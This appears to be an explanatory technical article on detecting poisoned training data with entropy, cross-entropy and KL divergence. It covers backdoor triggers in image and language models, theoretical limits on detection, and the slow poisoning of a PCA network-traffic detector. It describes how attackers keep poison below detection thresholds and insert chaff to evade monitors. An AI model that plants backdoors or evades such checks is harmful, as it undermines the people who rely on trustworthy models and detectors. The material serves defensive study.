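# Entropy and the detection of poisoned data: when statistical analysis can flag adversarial training data, and when it cannot

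## What entropy measures and how it can reveal poisoned data

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a system trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A spam filter learns from mail that people have marked as junk, and a language model learns from text gathered from the web. Anyone who can add examples to that data gains some influence over the system without touching its code. The added examples often share a recurring phrase, small patch of pixels or wrong label, because models learn associations through repetition. This shared feature may also make them measurably different from ordinary data. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable a source of symbols is, is the natural starting point for measuring that difference.

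Data poisoning is older than language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006. It targeted software that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a field that now covers classical machine learning, large language models and systems that keep learning while in use.

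### What poisoning is for

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguish three aims of poisoning attacks. An indiscriminate attack tries to make the model wrong as often as possible. In their example, the attacker's samples rotate the boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs until the classifier labels stop signs as speed limits. A targeted attack tries to change the model's answer for a few particular inputs without affecting the rest. A backdoor attack teaches the model to misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, which is a word, phrase or image pattern that the attacker planted in the training data. In the first demonstration on deep neural networks, the trigger was a digital sticker on a stop sign (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*).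 NIST files indiscriminate attacks under "availability" because they deny everyone the use of the system, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls them "untargeted".

An attacker who wants to cause general damage has to change the model substantially, according to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), which studies how someone controlling 1% of the training data could raise the test error by 10%. Targeted attacks need less control over the training set. NIST notes that general damage usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, because accuracy falls a long way, and calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. A backdoored model can also score normally on every ordinary test. Defenders worried about targeted or backdoor attacks therefore have good reason to examine the data before training.

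Checking training data by hand is impractical at the scale of the web. NIST cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text to make the best use of its computing budget. A person reading 250 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 370,000 years to read that much. The text can also change after a dataset is published. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed domain on the list and change what it serves. If the list includes a cryptographic hash of each page, a downloader can check whether the page has changed since the list's compiler visited it, but the hash cannot reveal poison that was already there.

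A data stream arrives continuously, and a system learns from it or filters it as it arrives, which leaves even less time to inspect it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's spam filter accepted. Even a patient reader would miss some poison, because in a clean-label attack the image looks normal and its label is right. For both reasons, defenders need a measure they can compute from the data.

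### Surprise, entropy and distance

Suppose a source emits four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each choice independent of the last. These probabilities are the clean distribution, the one that unpoisoned data follows. The surprise of a symbol with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so every halving of the probability adds one bit. An A carries 1 bit of surprise, a B carries 2, and a C or D carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise:

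H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per symbol.

Entropy is zero when one symbol is certain. With four symbols, its maximum is 2 bits, when all are equally likely. Entropy is also the smallest average number of binary digits per symbol needed to encode the source without loss. Here the code A = 0, B = 10, C = 110, D = 111 averages exactly 1.75 digits per symbol, which matches the entropy.

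On its own, entropy is a weak test for poison, because it ignores which symbol is which. A stream in which D takes half the places, C a quarter, and A and B an eighth each also has an entropy of 1.75 bits, though nobody who knew the clean source would mistake one for the other. What a defender usually wants is cross-entropy, the average surprise of the incoming data Q as measured by a model of the clean data P:

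H(Q, P) = −Σ Q(x) log₂ P(x).

The stream with reversed frequencies takes an average of 2.625 bits per symbol to encode under the clean model. The clean source's code wastes bits on this stream because it assigns its longest codewords to the symbols that are now most common.

Language-model researchers usually report the same quantity as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The clean source has a perplexity of 2^1.75, or about 3.4.

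Part of any cross-entropy is simply the data's own unpredictability, which no model could remove. Subtracting it leaves the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the extra bits per symbol paid for describing one source with a model of another:

KL(Q‖P) = H(Q, P) − H(Q) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)].

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so it is a distance only in a loose sense. If the incoming data contains a symbol to which the clean model gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite, so practical models assign a small probability to symbols that did not appear in their training data.

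Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It equals ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)| and ranges from 0 to 1. If a symbol is equally likely to have come from either source, the best possible guesser identifies the source correctly with probability ½(1 + TV).

Three other sources could replace the clean one. The first is uniform noise, in which all four symbols appear equally often. The second contains only A. The third repeats the block AAAABBCD endlessly.

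| Stream | Entropy from symbol counts (bits) | Cross-entropy under the clean model (bits) | Perplexity | KL divergence from symbol counts (bits) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform noise | 2.00 | 2.25 | 4.76 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only A | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AAAABBCD repeated | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.36 | 0 | 0 |

Noise averages 2.25 bits of surprise per symbol, against 1.75 for clean data, so a filter that rejects high surprise will reject it. The stream of A's averages only 1 bit per symbol, because A is the most likely symbol under the clean model. This makes it less surprising than clean data, even though its KL divergence is four times that of the noise and its total variation distance is twice as large. A filter that rejects only data above a perplexity limit would always let the A's through, so catching them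 requires a two-sided test that also rejects data that is too predictable.

All of this assumes that the defender knows the clean distribution. In practice nobody does, so the defender estimates it from data believed to be clean, and the result depends on the quality of that estimate. In the extreme case where the defender's model gives every symbol probability 1/4, every stream in the table takes exactly 2 bits per symbol to encode, and none of them stands out.

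### Order, blocks and compression

In the last row of the table, every eight symbols of the repeated block contain four A's, two B's, one C and one D, the same mixture as the clean data. Every measure so far depends only on how often each symbol appears, so each gives the clean value. A two-sided test therefore does no better than a one-sided one, although a person would notice the repetition within a line or two.

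The remedy is to count longer units. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive symbols, so n-gram counts reflect the order of symbols as well as their frequency. Four symbols make sixteen possible pairs, but only six occur in the repeated stream. AA accounts for three eighths of the pairs, and AB, BB, BC, CD and DA for one eighth each. The ten missing pairs, such as BA and AC, make up 29/64, or about 45%, of neighbouring pairs in clean data. AB is equally common in both streams, so counting only that pair would not reveal the difference. Across all sixteen pairs, the entropy per pair falls from 3.5 bits in the clean source to about 2.4 in the repeated one.

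The repetition is clearer in longer runs of symbols. The next symbol in the repeated stream carries about 0.66 bits of surprise on average when the previous symbol is known, and none when the previous four are known, because each run of four occurs at only one place in the block. Accounting for order, the stream's entropy per symbol is therefore zero, but encoding it with the clean model still takes 1.75 bits per symbol. This puts the repeated block 1.75 bits per symbol from the clean source, further than the stream of A's, even though its distance is zero when measured by symbol counts alone.

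The entropy of natural language also depends on the order of its letters. Letters drawn at random at their English frequencies form gibberish, but if each letter depends on the two before it, the strings start to resemble words. A test that counted only single letters would accept both. A uniformly random string of letters and spaces has an entropy of about 4.75 bits per character, while published estimates for English range from 0.6 to 1.3, and much of the difference comes from order.

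Counting long n-grams soon becomes impractical because the number of possible n-grams multiplies with each added symbol, and most never appear in any sample. Compression is a practical alternative. Entropy is the limit to which data can shrink without loss, so dividing the compressed file's size in bits by the number of symbols in the original gives an estimate of the entropy per symbol that errs on the high side. General-purpose compressors replace a repeated passage with a short reference to its earlier appearance, so they can reduce a long run of AAAABBCD or of A's to almost nothing without a model of the clean source. On average, they cannot compress clean data below 1.75 bits per symbol or noise below 2. Short items compress poorly whatever they contain, because they offer little earlier material to refer back to.

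A compressor exploits only the regularities its designers built it to exploit. A short program can generate the digits of π, but an ordinary compressor shrinks them no more than it would random digits. Any statistic likewise detects only the patterns it measures, so a report that data passed an entropy test is incomplete without what the entropy was measured on, over what length, and against which model. Backdoors pose a stricter form of this problem. NIST describes a result that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

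### How good is a test?

A test gives each item a score and flags the items whose scores fall in some range. Its true-positive rate is the share of poisoned items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Widening the range to catch more poisoned items tends to flag more clean ones too.

Suppose each item is 80 symbols long, the length of ten copies of the repeated block, and is scored by its average surprise under the clean model. Clean items score around 1.75 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 that shrinks as items get longer. Flagging everything above 2 bits catches about 99.5% of the noise items but none of the other two poisons, with a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. Also flagging everything below 1.5 bits catches every item made only of A's and raises the false-positive rate to about 0.6%. Neither threshold catches the repeated block,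 which can be detected only by counting pairs or using a compressor.

Even a test with a small false-positive rate can flag more clean items than poisoned ones, because poison is usually rare. The poisoning rate is the share of a dataset that is poisoned. If it is one in a thousand, a million items include 1,000 poisoned ones. If those are all noise, the one-sided test flags 995 of them along with about 3,000 clean items, so about three in four of the items it discards are clean.

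To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Average surprise has an AUROC above 0.999 against the noise, 0.50 against the repeated block, and practically 0 against the stream of A's. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. A value near 0 means the score separates the two groups almost perfectly, but poisoned items score lower than clean ones, not higher as the analyst assumed. Flagging low scores instead would catch the A's but miss the noise.

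### Testing items, datasets and models

The tests so far have judged one item at a time. Most filtering of training data does the same, on the premise, as NIST puts it, that poisoned samples are typically different from regular ones. This makes it easy to remove flagged items. One early method adds a sample to the training set and excludes it if the model's accuracy drops. This measures harm directly but requires retraining the model for each sample, and later methods have tried to reduce the computation.

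Testing a whole dataset can reveal poison that testing items one at a time would miss. An 80-symbol item made of the repeated block scores exactly 1.75 bits, which is as typical as a score can be. About one clean item in twenty has the same score, so the score isn't enough to reject an item. But if 5% of the collection consists of these poisoned items, about one item in ten will score exactly 1.75, twice the expected share, and a histogram of a large collection will show the spike. The test still can't identify which items are poisoned, because about half of those in the spike are clean. Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six families, from cleaning the training data to reconstructing the trigger, but whole-dataset tests don't have their own family.

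The remaining option is to train the model and examine the result. A defender can inspect its representations, the vectors of numbers by which an inner layer encodes each input, or search for a trigger that reliably flips its answers. This can expose a backdoor even if its training examples looked ordinary, because the attack works only if those examples affected the model. Examining the model is also the only option for someone who receives it from a third party and cannot see the training data. The drawback is the amount of computing required. One method that NIST describes trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models, which requires first training thousands of models for the classifier to learn from.

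Fendley and colleagues make a matching distinction on the attacker's side between input stealthiness, which is how well the poisoned data avoids detection, and model stealthiness, which is how well the poisoned model avoids it. They also found papers that use "stealthy" to mean only that the attacker poisoned a small fraction of the data. An attack can easily have one of these properties without the others. A few hundred copies of one odd sentence would be a tiny fraction of a web-scale dataset, but a search for duplicates would easily find them, whatever their effect on the model.

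## How much evidence a poison leaves

Someone who poisons a dataset wants to change the model without being detected, and doing better at one usually means doing worse at the other. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) formulates the attack as an optimisation that balances the poisoned model's error against the risk of detection, with a weight for how much risk the attacker will accept. Bits are the natural unit for the defender's evidence, and the KL divergence determines how many bits a poison leaves.

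### Evidence in one document

Suppose a defender knows both the clean distribution P and the distribution Q that the poison follows, and has to decide which of them produced a document of k symbols. The best possible test adds up the log-likelihood ratio of the symbols:

L = Σ log₂ [Q(xᵢ)/P(xᵢ)].

Each bit of L doubles the odds that the document is poison. If the clean source is the four-symbol one from the previous section and the poison is uniform noise, an A counts for −1 bit, because noise emits it half as often as the clean source does. A B counts for 0, and a C or a D for +1. Noise contains all four equally often, so its average is ¼(−1 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.25 bits per symbol. For any P and Q, the average of log₂(Q/P) over symbols drawn from Q is by definition the KL divergence KL(Q‖P), so a poisoned document carries k × KL(Q‖P) bits of evidence on average. In a clean document, L falls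 by an average of KL(P‖Q) bits per symbol, which is also 0.25 in this example.

A hundred symbols of noise therefore yield about 25 bits of evidence. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, among tests that keep the share of missed poison below a fixed level, the lowest achievable false-positive rate falls roughly as 2 to the power −k × KL(Q‖P). With 25 bits, that rate is about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 in 100 million, and a document twice as long would lower it to about 1 in 10¹⁵.

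The lemma fixes only the exponent, so the estimate above is rough for documents this short. The evidence in 100-symbol noise documents averages about 25 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. To catch 90% of them, the defender has to set the threshold at 15 bits, which about 1.6 clean documents in a million will exceed. This false-positive rate is about fifty times the earlier estimate, but still very low.

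The calculation also assumes that symbols are independent, which they are not in real text. If a clean page has a refrain, a test that assumes independence counts the refrain's unusual words again at every repeat, so clean pages score high more often than the formula predicts. Dependence can also help the defender. For example, only a test that accounts for order can catch the repeated block AAAABBCD. The other assumption, that the defender knows Q, favors the defender more, and dropping it changes the results considerably.

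### Evidence in a whole dataset

Now let a fraction e of the dataset be poison. A random item then follows the mixture (1−e)P + eQ, which differs from P by e(Q − P) at every point. Halving the sum of the absolute differences gives

TV((1−e)P + eQ, P) = e × TV(Q, P).

The total variation distance from the clean source is 0.25 for pure noise and 0.0025 for a stream with 1% noise. The KL divergence shrinks faster, as the square of the noise fraction when that fraction is small. It is 0.25 bits per symbol for pure noise and about 0.00003 for 1% noise.

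A large dataset makes up for some of this, because averaging many items reduces random error. Suppose each item has some statistic, such as its average surprise, with standard deviation s among clean items, and suppose poisoned items score higher by D on average. With m poisoned items among n, the dataset's average rises by mD/n. Chance alone moves that average by about s/√n. Dividing the shift by the chance variation gives the number of standard errors by which the poison stands out:

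z = (mD/n) ÷ (s/√n) = mD/(s√n).

Suppose a dataset of n = 100 million documents contains m = 250 poisoned ones, the number in an experiment by Souly and colleagues described in the section on poisoned text. If each poisoned document is plainly odd, three standard deviations above the clean average, then z = 250 × 3/10,000 = 0.075. Analysts commonly want a z of at least 2 or 3 before they accept an effect, so the average would not reveal the poisoning. Reaching z = 3 would take 10,000 poisoned documents. The number needed grows with √n, so a fixed number of poisoned documents becomes harder to detect as the dataset grows.

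An average is a blunt instrument, however, and its failure doesn't mean that no test of the dataset could succeed. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, derive a limit that holds for every test. A detector that has to say whether a dataset is clean or poisoned, with even odds beforehand, errs with probability at least

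½ − ½ × e × n × TV(Q, P).

The product e × n is the expected number of poisoned items. If that number is one, and the item's distribution is at distance 0.1 from clean data, every detector is wrong at least 45% of the time. With 250 items, this minimum error rate falls to zero once the distance passes 1/250, so the bound neither rules out nor guarantees a good test of the 100 million documents. Such a test has to look for rare scores and ignore the common ones.

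### False alarms when poison is rare

A test that examines each document separately and flags 90% of poisoned ones and 1% of clean ones would flag 225 of the 250 poisoned documents in the same dataset, along with about 1 million clean ones. Only about one in 4,400 flagged documents would be poisoned. The total number of flags would not reveal the poison either, because the number of clean documents flagged varies by about 1,000 by chance, and the poison adds only 225.

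For half the flags to be right, only 225 clean documents can be flagged, which requires a false-positive rate of about 2.25 in a million. That corresponds to about 19 bits of evidence, roughly the amount needed to overcome the starting odds of 1 to 400,000 that any given document is poisoned. The 100-symbol noise document barely meets this requirement, at 1.6 in a million. At a rate of 2.25 in a million, the total number of flags is also informative, because a clean dataset would produce 225, give or take 15, while the poisoned one produces 450. But the defender has to know the expected 225 accurately, which depends on how often clean documents reach extreme scores, and that is the part of the distribution with the least data.

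The usefulness of the 1% test depends on what happens to the flagged documents. Someone assembling training data can delete them all. This shrinks the dataset by 1%, which will rarely matter, and reduces the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 25. But a filter for unusual text removes unusual clean text, such as verse or a rare dialect, more often than ordinary prose. The test is much less useful for identifying the poisoner, because someone who accused whoever wrote each flagged document would be wrong about 4,400 times for each time they were right.

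Combining flags can supply the missing bits. A flag from the 1% test provides log₂(90/1), or about 6.5 bits, so flags from three independent tests of that quality add up to 19.5. Requiring all three would leave 182 poisoned documents and about 100 clean ones. But independent tests are hard to find, because a clean document that is odd in one respect tends to be odd in others. Grouping documents by source can be more effective. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website, the 1% test alone would flag about 225 of its pages, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

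The false-positive rate is therefore the number to look for in any report on a detector. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all the defences they examined had been tested only on backdoored models, with no figure for how often they flag a clean one.

### When the defender does not know the poison

The log-likelihood ratio has Q in its numerator, so a defender who knows only P can compute how surprising a document is, but not how much better some poison would explain it. Pichler and colleagues compare detectors with different knowledge. A detector that knows both distributions can use the log-likelihood ratio of the whole dataset, and no other test errs less often. A detector that knows only the clean distribution has to work for every Q that is sufficiently far from P, and they prove that no detector can guarantee this when the number of possible items is infinite. For any such detector,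 there is some pair of clean and poison distributions on which it does no better than random guessing. A larger sample of clean data doesn't help, because the result holds even when the detector knows the clean distribution perfectly.

Suppose clean items are drawn uniformly from a huge collection and poisoned items from a secret subset one tenth its size. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.9, so a detector with access to the subset could easily tell them apart. For a detector without that access, each poisoned item looks like any other member of the collection. The only clue is that poisoned items repeat sooner, because they come from a smaller pool, and repeats appear only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the pool's size. The finite version of the theorem contains the same square root. There are 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible colour images of 32 by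 32 pixels at 256 levels per channel, so the required dataset is around 2¹²²⁸⁸ images. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is feasible only for the smallest tabular datasets.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the paper states explicitly that detection can work in specific scenarios. The theorem rules out a detector that makes no assumptions about the attack. The section on poison that looks like clean data covers stricter limits from cryptography.

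### Why a small poison can still have an effect

A poison that is hard to detect because it barely changes the data also barely changes some models. The mixture can shift the average of any quantity that ranges from 0 to 1 by at most e × TV(Q, P). The share of documents that contain a given word is one such average. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, the shift is at most 2.5 in a million, so a model that depended smoothly on a few such averages would hardly change.

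Large models also learn what to do in rare circumstances, where the overall poisoning rate is the wrong measure of a poison's influence. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in 250 poisoned documents and in no clean ones. Every example the model sees of what follows that phrase is then poisoned, no matter how many other documents the dataset contains. The model can memorise the association without losing anything it learned elsewhere. In principle, the phrase's rarity also makes it detectable, because its probability under the clean distribution is close to zero and its log-likelihood ratio is very large. But a web-scale dataset contains many harmless phrases that occur in a few hundred documents, and the defender doesn't know which phrase to count.

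Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how much more conspicuous each poisoned item must be as the poison becomes rarer. They model two classes of data, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The attacker takes a fraction of one class, shifts those points in a fixed direction (the trigger) and gives them the other class's label. For a linear classifier, which also describes networks whose internal representations stay fixed during training, the shift needed for a given success rate scales as the poisoning rate to the power −1/2, so a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can adapt a feature to the data, as modern networks do, the power is −1/4, and a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. The feature it learns is the trigger itself. In both cases, the loss of accuracy on clean inputs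 is proportional to the square of the poisoning rate.

For Gaussian data, the trigger increases each poisoned item's KL divergence, measured here in bits, by an amount proportional to the square of the trigger's strength. If an attacker uses a hundredth as many poisoned items against the linear classifier, each one needs a trigger that leaves a hundred times as much evidence, so the total trigger evidence stays the same. Against the model that learns features, each item leaves only ten times as much, so the total falls to a tenth. The exact theory covers a single artificial neuron with unlimited data. In experiments on synthetic data and three standard image datasets, Seddik and Seddik found that a weaker trigger was enough against networks that learn features at every poisoning rate they tried. The section on backdoor triggers gives measured trade-off curves for images.

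### Must an effective poison be detectable?

A more optimistic argument starts from the poison's effect. If a poison works, a model trained on the poisoned data must behave differently from one trained on clean data, and defenders can test for that difference. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument precise and claims to prove that effective poisoning can always be detected.

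Their central notion is exchangeability. A sequence of data points is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint probability unchanged, as with cards from a well-shuffled deck. This is a weaker assumption than independence, and it is the only one conformal prediction needs. Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible labels for an input instead of a single label. It scores how badly each candidate label fits a dataset, computes the share of known examples that fit at least as badly, and keeps each label whose share exceeds a threshold ε. If the input and the dataset are exchangeable, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε.

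The *Conformal Separability Test* that Esfandiari and colleagues build on this computes two such sets for the same input, one from data known to be clean and one from the suspect data, and flags the input if the sets have no label in common. This should rarely happen if the suspect data is also clean. Each set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, so if the two are independent, both contain it with probability at least (1 − ε)². With ε = 0.05, the sets are disjoint at most 9.75% of the time, or at most 10% without independence, which is a questionable assumption for two sets computed for the same input. Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective on an input if the clean data makes the attacker's label implausible and the poisoned data makes every other label implausible. An effective attack therefore always produces disjoint sets, and the poisoned item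 cannot be exchangeable with the clean data.

The result depends heavily on the definition of effectiveness, which guarantees a visible difference between two models on an input that contains the trigger. A defender may have neither a clean dataset to train the comparison model on nor an example of the trigger. The definition also explains why the result is compatible with the theorem of Pichler and colleagues, whose detectors have to recognise every distant distribution, including those with no useful effect on a model.

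Esfandiari and colleagues based their measure of fit on the entropy of the model's output, counting evenly spread predictions as a worse fit. They pasted a small patch onto images from CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They then tested 500 poisoned and 500 clean images that the models had not seen in training. The results below are for ε = 0.05.

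| Dataset | Poisoning rate as printed | Attack success | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 0.002 | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.01 | 98% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR10 | 1 | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002 | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 88% | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 100% | 1.7% | 0% |

The paper's tables label these rates as percentages, but its conclusion treats them as fractions, so 0.002 could mean one image in 50,000 or one in 500. Under either reading, the test detects more of the poisoned images when the attack works better. At the lowest rate on traffic signs, the test misses nearly all of them, but the attack doesn't work either. In the first row, the attack succeeds 69% of the time, which is enough to be useful to an attacker, yet the test misses almost half of its images. Samples of 500 are also too small to reveal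 much about rare false alarms. Finding no false alarms among 500 clean images is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6%, thousands of times the rate needed to search for 250 documents in 100 million.

The test did well against a subtler attack, Witches' Brew, which makes tiny changes to correctly labelled images so that the model misclassifies one particular unaltered image. Over 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, with 1.1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 35% of the time. With ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%.

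Esfandiari and colleagues don't know how much clean data the test needs. The proof covers only attacks that alter existing examples in data with a finite set of labels, which excludes regression, time series and attacks that only add items. A poisoned item cannot be exchangeable with clean data, but they have not ruled out that it could be identically distributed. In that case, each item would look right on its own, and only the items' order or frequency would be off.

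### How damage grows with the poisoning rate

A poison can also make a model worse without planting a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) ask how fast a language model's perplexity on clean text rises as the share of poison in its pre-training data grows.

For a well-behaved model, the damage from poisoning grows as the square of e, the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Suppose a model has a single adjustable parameter θ, with a loss of ½θ² on clean data and ½(θ − 1)² on poison. Training on clean data gives θ = 0. Training on the mixture minimises (1 − e) × ½θ² + e × ½(θ − 1)², which gives θ = e and a loss of ½e² on clean data. The parameter moves in proportion to the poison, but it starts at the minimum of the clean loss, where small movements barely increase that loss. Halder and colleagues prove that damage generically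 grows as e² if the losses are analytic (smooth enough to expand in powers of the parameters) and the clean optimum is a proper minimum.

Dataset-wide evidence also grows as e², because z is proportional to e and the corresponding number of bits is proportional to z². In this smooth case, halving the poisoning rate cuts both damage and evidence to a quarter. If damage instead grows as a power of e below 2, lowering the rate helps the poisoner, because damage falls more slowly than evidence.

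In Halder and colleagues' training runs, the damage approximately followed a power law with a non-integer exponent, which the smooth theory cannot produce. They trained models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned chat exchanges, each containing a fixed trigger followed by either random gibberish or French text. Every poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture and training schedule. The exponent drifted during training and differed between model sizes, so no single value can be carried over to other models.

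To explain how such exponents can arise, they solve a simpler model exactly. Each training example informs one of very many coordinates, and the clean examples are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme values carry much of the signal. A number q describes how heavy the tail is, and a lower q means more extreme values. The learner clips values above a level τ. A higher τ preserves more of the clean signal but lets each poisoned example do more harm, so the best τ depends on e.

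If there are only a few examples per coordinate, a single poisoned example dominates any coordinate it lands on. A share of coordinates proportional to e then suffers an error of order τ², and clipping adds an error of about τ to the power −q. Balancing e × τ² against the clipping error gives damage that grows as e to the power q/(q+2). If examples are plentiful, clean data dilutes the poison on every coordinate before the errors are squared, and damage grows as e to the power 2 − 2/q. For q = 2 the exponents are ½ and 1, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage 10-fold with scarce data and 100-fold with ample data, compared with 10,000-fold in the smooth case. Simulations matched both exponents for q between 1.5 and 4, and showed the shift from the second to the first as data became scarcer. In this model the poisoned labels grow with τ, so each poisoned item becomes more extreme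 as the poison becomes rarer, and individual items carry some of the evidence that the dataset as a whole loses.

The step from the solvable model to language models is the weakest part of the theory. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like clipping, because a little poison can push the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but training is slow in those directions. They found the heavy-tailed pattern of flatness that this requires in one model of 168 million parameters, and they present the rest as modelling hypotheses. They used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do, and they measured general quality, not whether the trigger worked. They also warn that the observed law may not hold at arbitrarily small rates, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of 250 documents in 100 million.

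## Network traffic: slow poisoning of a detector that keeps learning

Researchers were using entropy to detect network attacks well before language models learned from web text. Every packet carries the addresses of its sender and its destination, along with a port number at each end that identifies the program involved. Counting each of these four values over five minutes of traffic gives four distributions, and many attacks change the entropy of at least one of them. Attackers can also add traffic of their own, so a detector that learns from traffic is open to poisoning.

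### The entropy of addresses and ports

In a port scan, someone probes many ports on one machine to find a program that will respond. Suppose 64 ordinary packets are spread evenly across eight machines and eight ports, so the destination addresses and the ports each have an entropy of 3 bits. A scan then sends 64 more packets to one of those machines, each to a different port that the ordinary packets didn't use. The entropy of the ports rises to 5.5 bits. The entropy of the addresses falls to about 2.2 bits, because one machine now receives 56% of the packets.

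A flood, or denial-of-service attack, is an attempt to overwhelm a machine with traffic. If the 64 extra packets all go to one port on one machine, the entropies of the destination addresses and ports both fall to 2.2 bits. If the packets also carry many forged sender addresses, the entropy of the source addresses rises while the other two fall. A detector therefore has to check for changes in both directions, like the two-sided test that detected both noise and the stream of A's.

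Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, tracked these four entropies for three weeks on each of two research networks, Abilene in the United States and Géant in Europe, and compared the results with those of a detector that measured only traffic volume. Of 444 anomalies in Abilene, entropy alone detected 258, volume alone detected 152, and both detected only 34. The split in Géant was similar. They inspected the Abilene anomalies by hand and found 30 port scans and 28 network scans, which probe the same port on many machines. The volume detector had missed all 58 scans. They judged 43 of the 444 anomalies to be false alarms, or about two a day, and could not classify another 64.

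They also added recorded attacks to the Abilene data at varying strengths. Using entropy, they detected about 80% of worm scans that made up only 0.63% of the traffic between two points on the network, where measuring volume was useless. Entropy had a smaller advantage for floods from a single source, which mostly show up as extra traffic.

Lakhina and colleagues argued that forged addresses would usually help the defender, because they disturb the distributions. To go unnoticed, an attacker would have to imitate the typical addresses and ports of each route, which they considered difficult. But their detector learned what was typical from the traffic itself, so an attacker might instead be able to change what it learned.

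### How the detector learns what is normal

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of related measurements. Lakhina and colleagues first applied PCA to the volume of traffic on each link, and later to entropies. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied how to poison the volume-based detector. Its data from the Abilene network contained measurements of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 sets a week.

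PCA treats each set as a point in a space of 54 dimensions. After subtracting each link's average, it finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four directions capture most of the variation in Abilene. The space they span is called the "normal subspace". The detector splits every new measurement into a part that lies in this subspace and a residual that does not, and raises an alarm if the residual's squared length exceeds a threshold.

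When two links carry similar traffic, plotting one against the other gives a long cloud of points along the diagonal. Suppose the variance is 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it, which gives each link a variance of 5. The normal subspace is the diagonal. A flood of size F on the first link lies at 45 degrees to the diagonal, so its squared residual is 0.5F².

Now suppose an attacker has spent the training period adding irregular traffic to the first link, with a variance of 4 and unrelated to the ordinary traffic. The direction of greatest variation turns towards that link, from 45 degrees away to about 32, and the same flood leaves a squared residual of only 0.28F². Ordinary residuals also grow, from a variance of 1 to about 2.5, so a threshold based on them rises too. Together, these changes more than double the size of the flood that can pass without an alarm. The added traffic only has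 to make variation on that link look normal, so it doesn't need to resemble an attack.

### One week of poison or several

Rubinstein and colleagues studied a detector that its operator retrains each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the detector flagged. The attacker adds extra traffic, called chaff, to the route of a flood planned for later. The attack's success rate is the share of simulated floods that the detector then misses.

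*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, an earlier short paper by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), tested attackers with little knowledge of the network. An attacker who could see the traffic on the link where the route began did better than one who added chaff at random. The 2009 paper added an attacker who could see every link and knew the future traffic. Such an attacker is unrealistic, but the test indicates the most damage the method could do. The figures below come from both papers.

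| Poisoning | Added traffic on the affected links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% |
| One week, attacker sees one link | 4% | 8% |
| One week, attacker sees one link | 10% | 24% |
| One week, attacker sees everything | 10% | 38% |
| One week, attacker sees everything | 30% | about 90% |
| Three weeks, gradual | 5% more each week | 50% |

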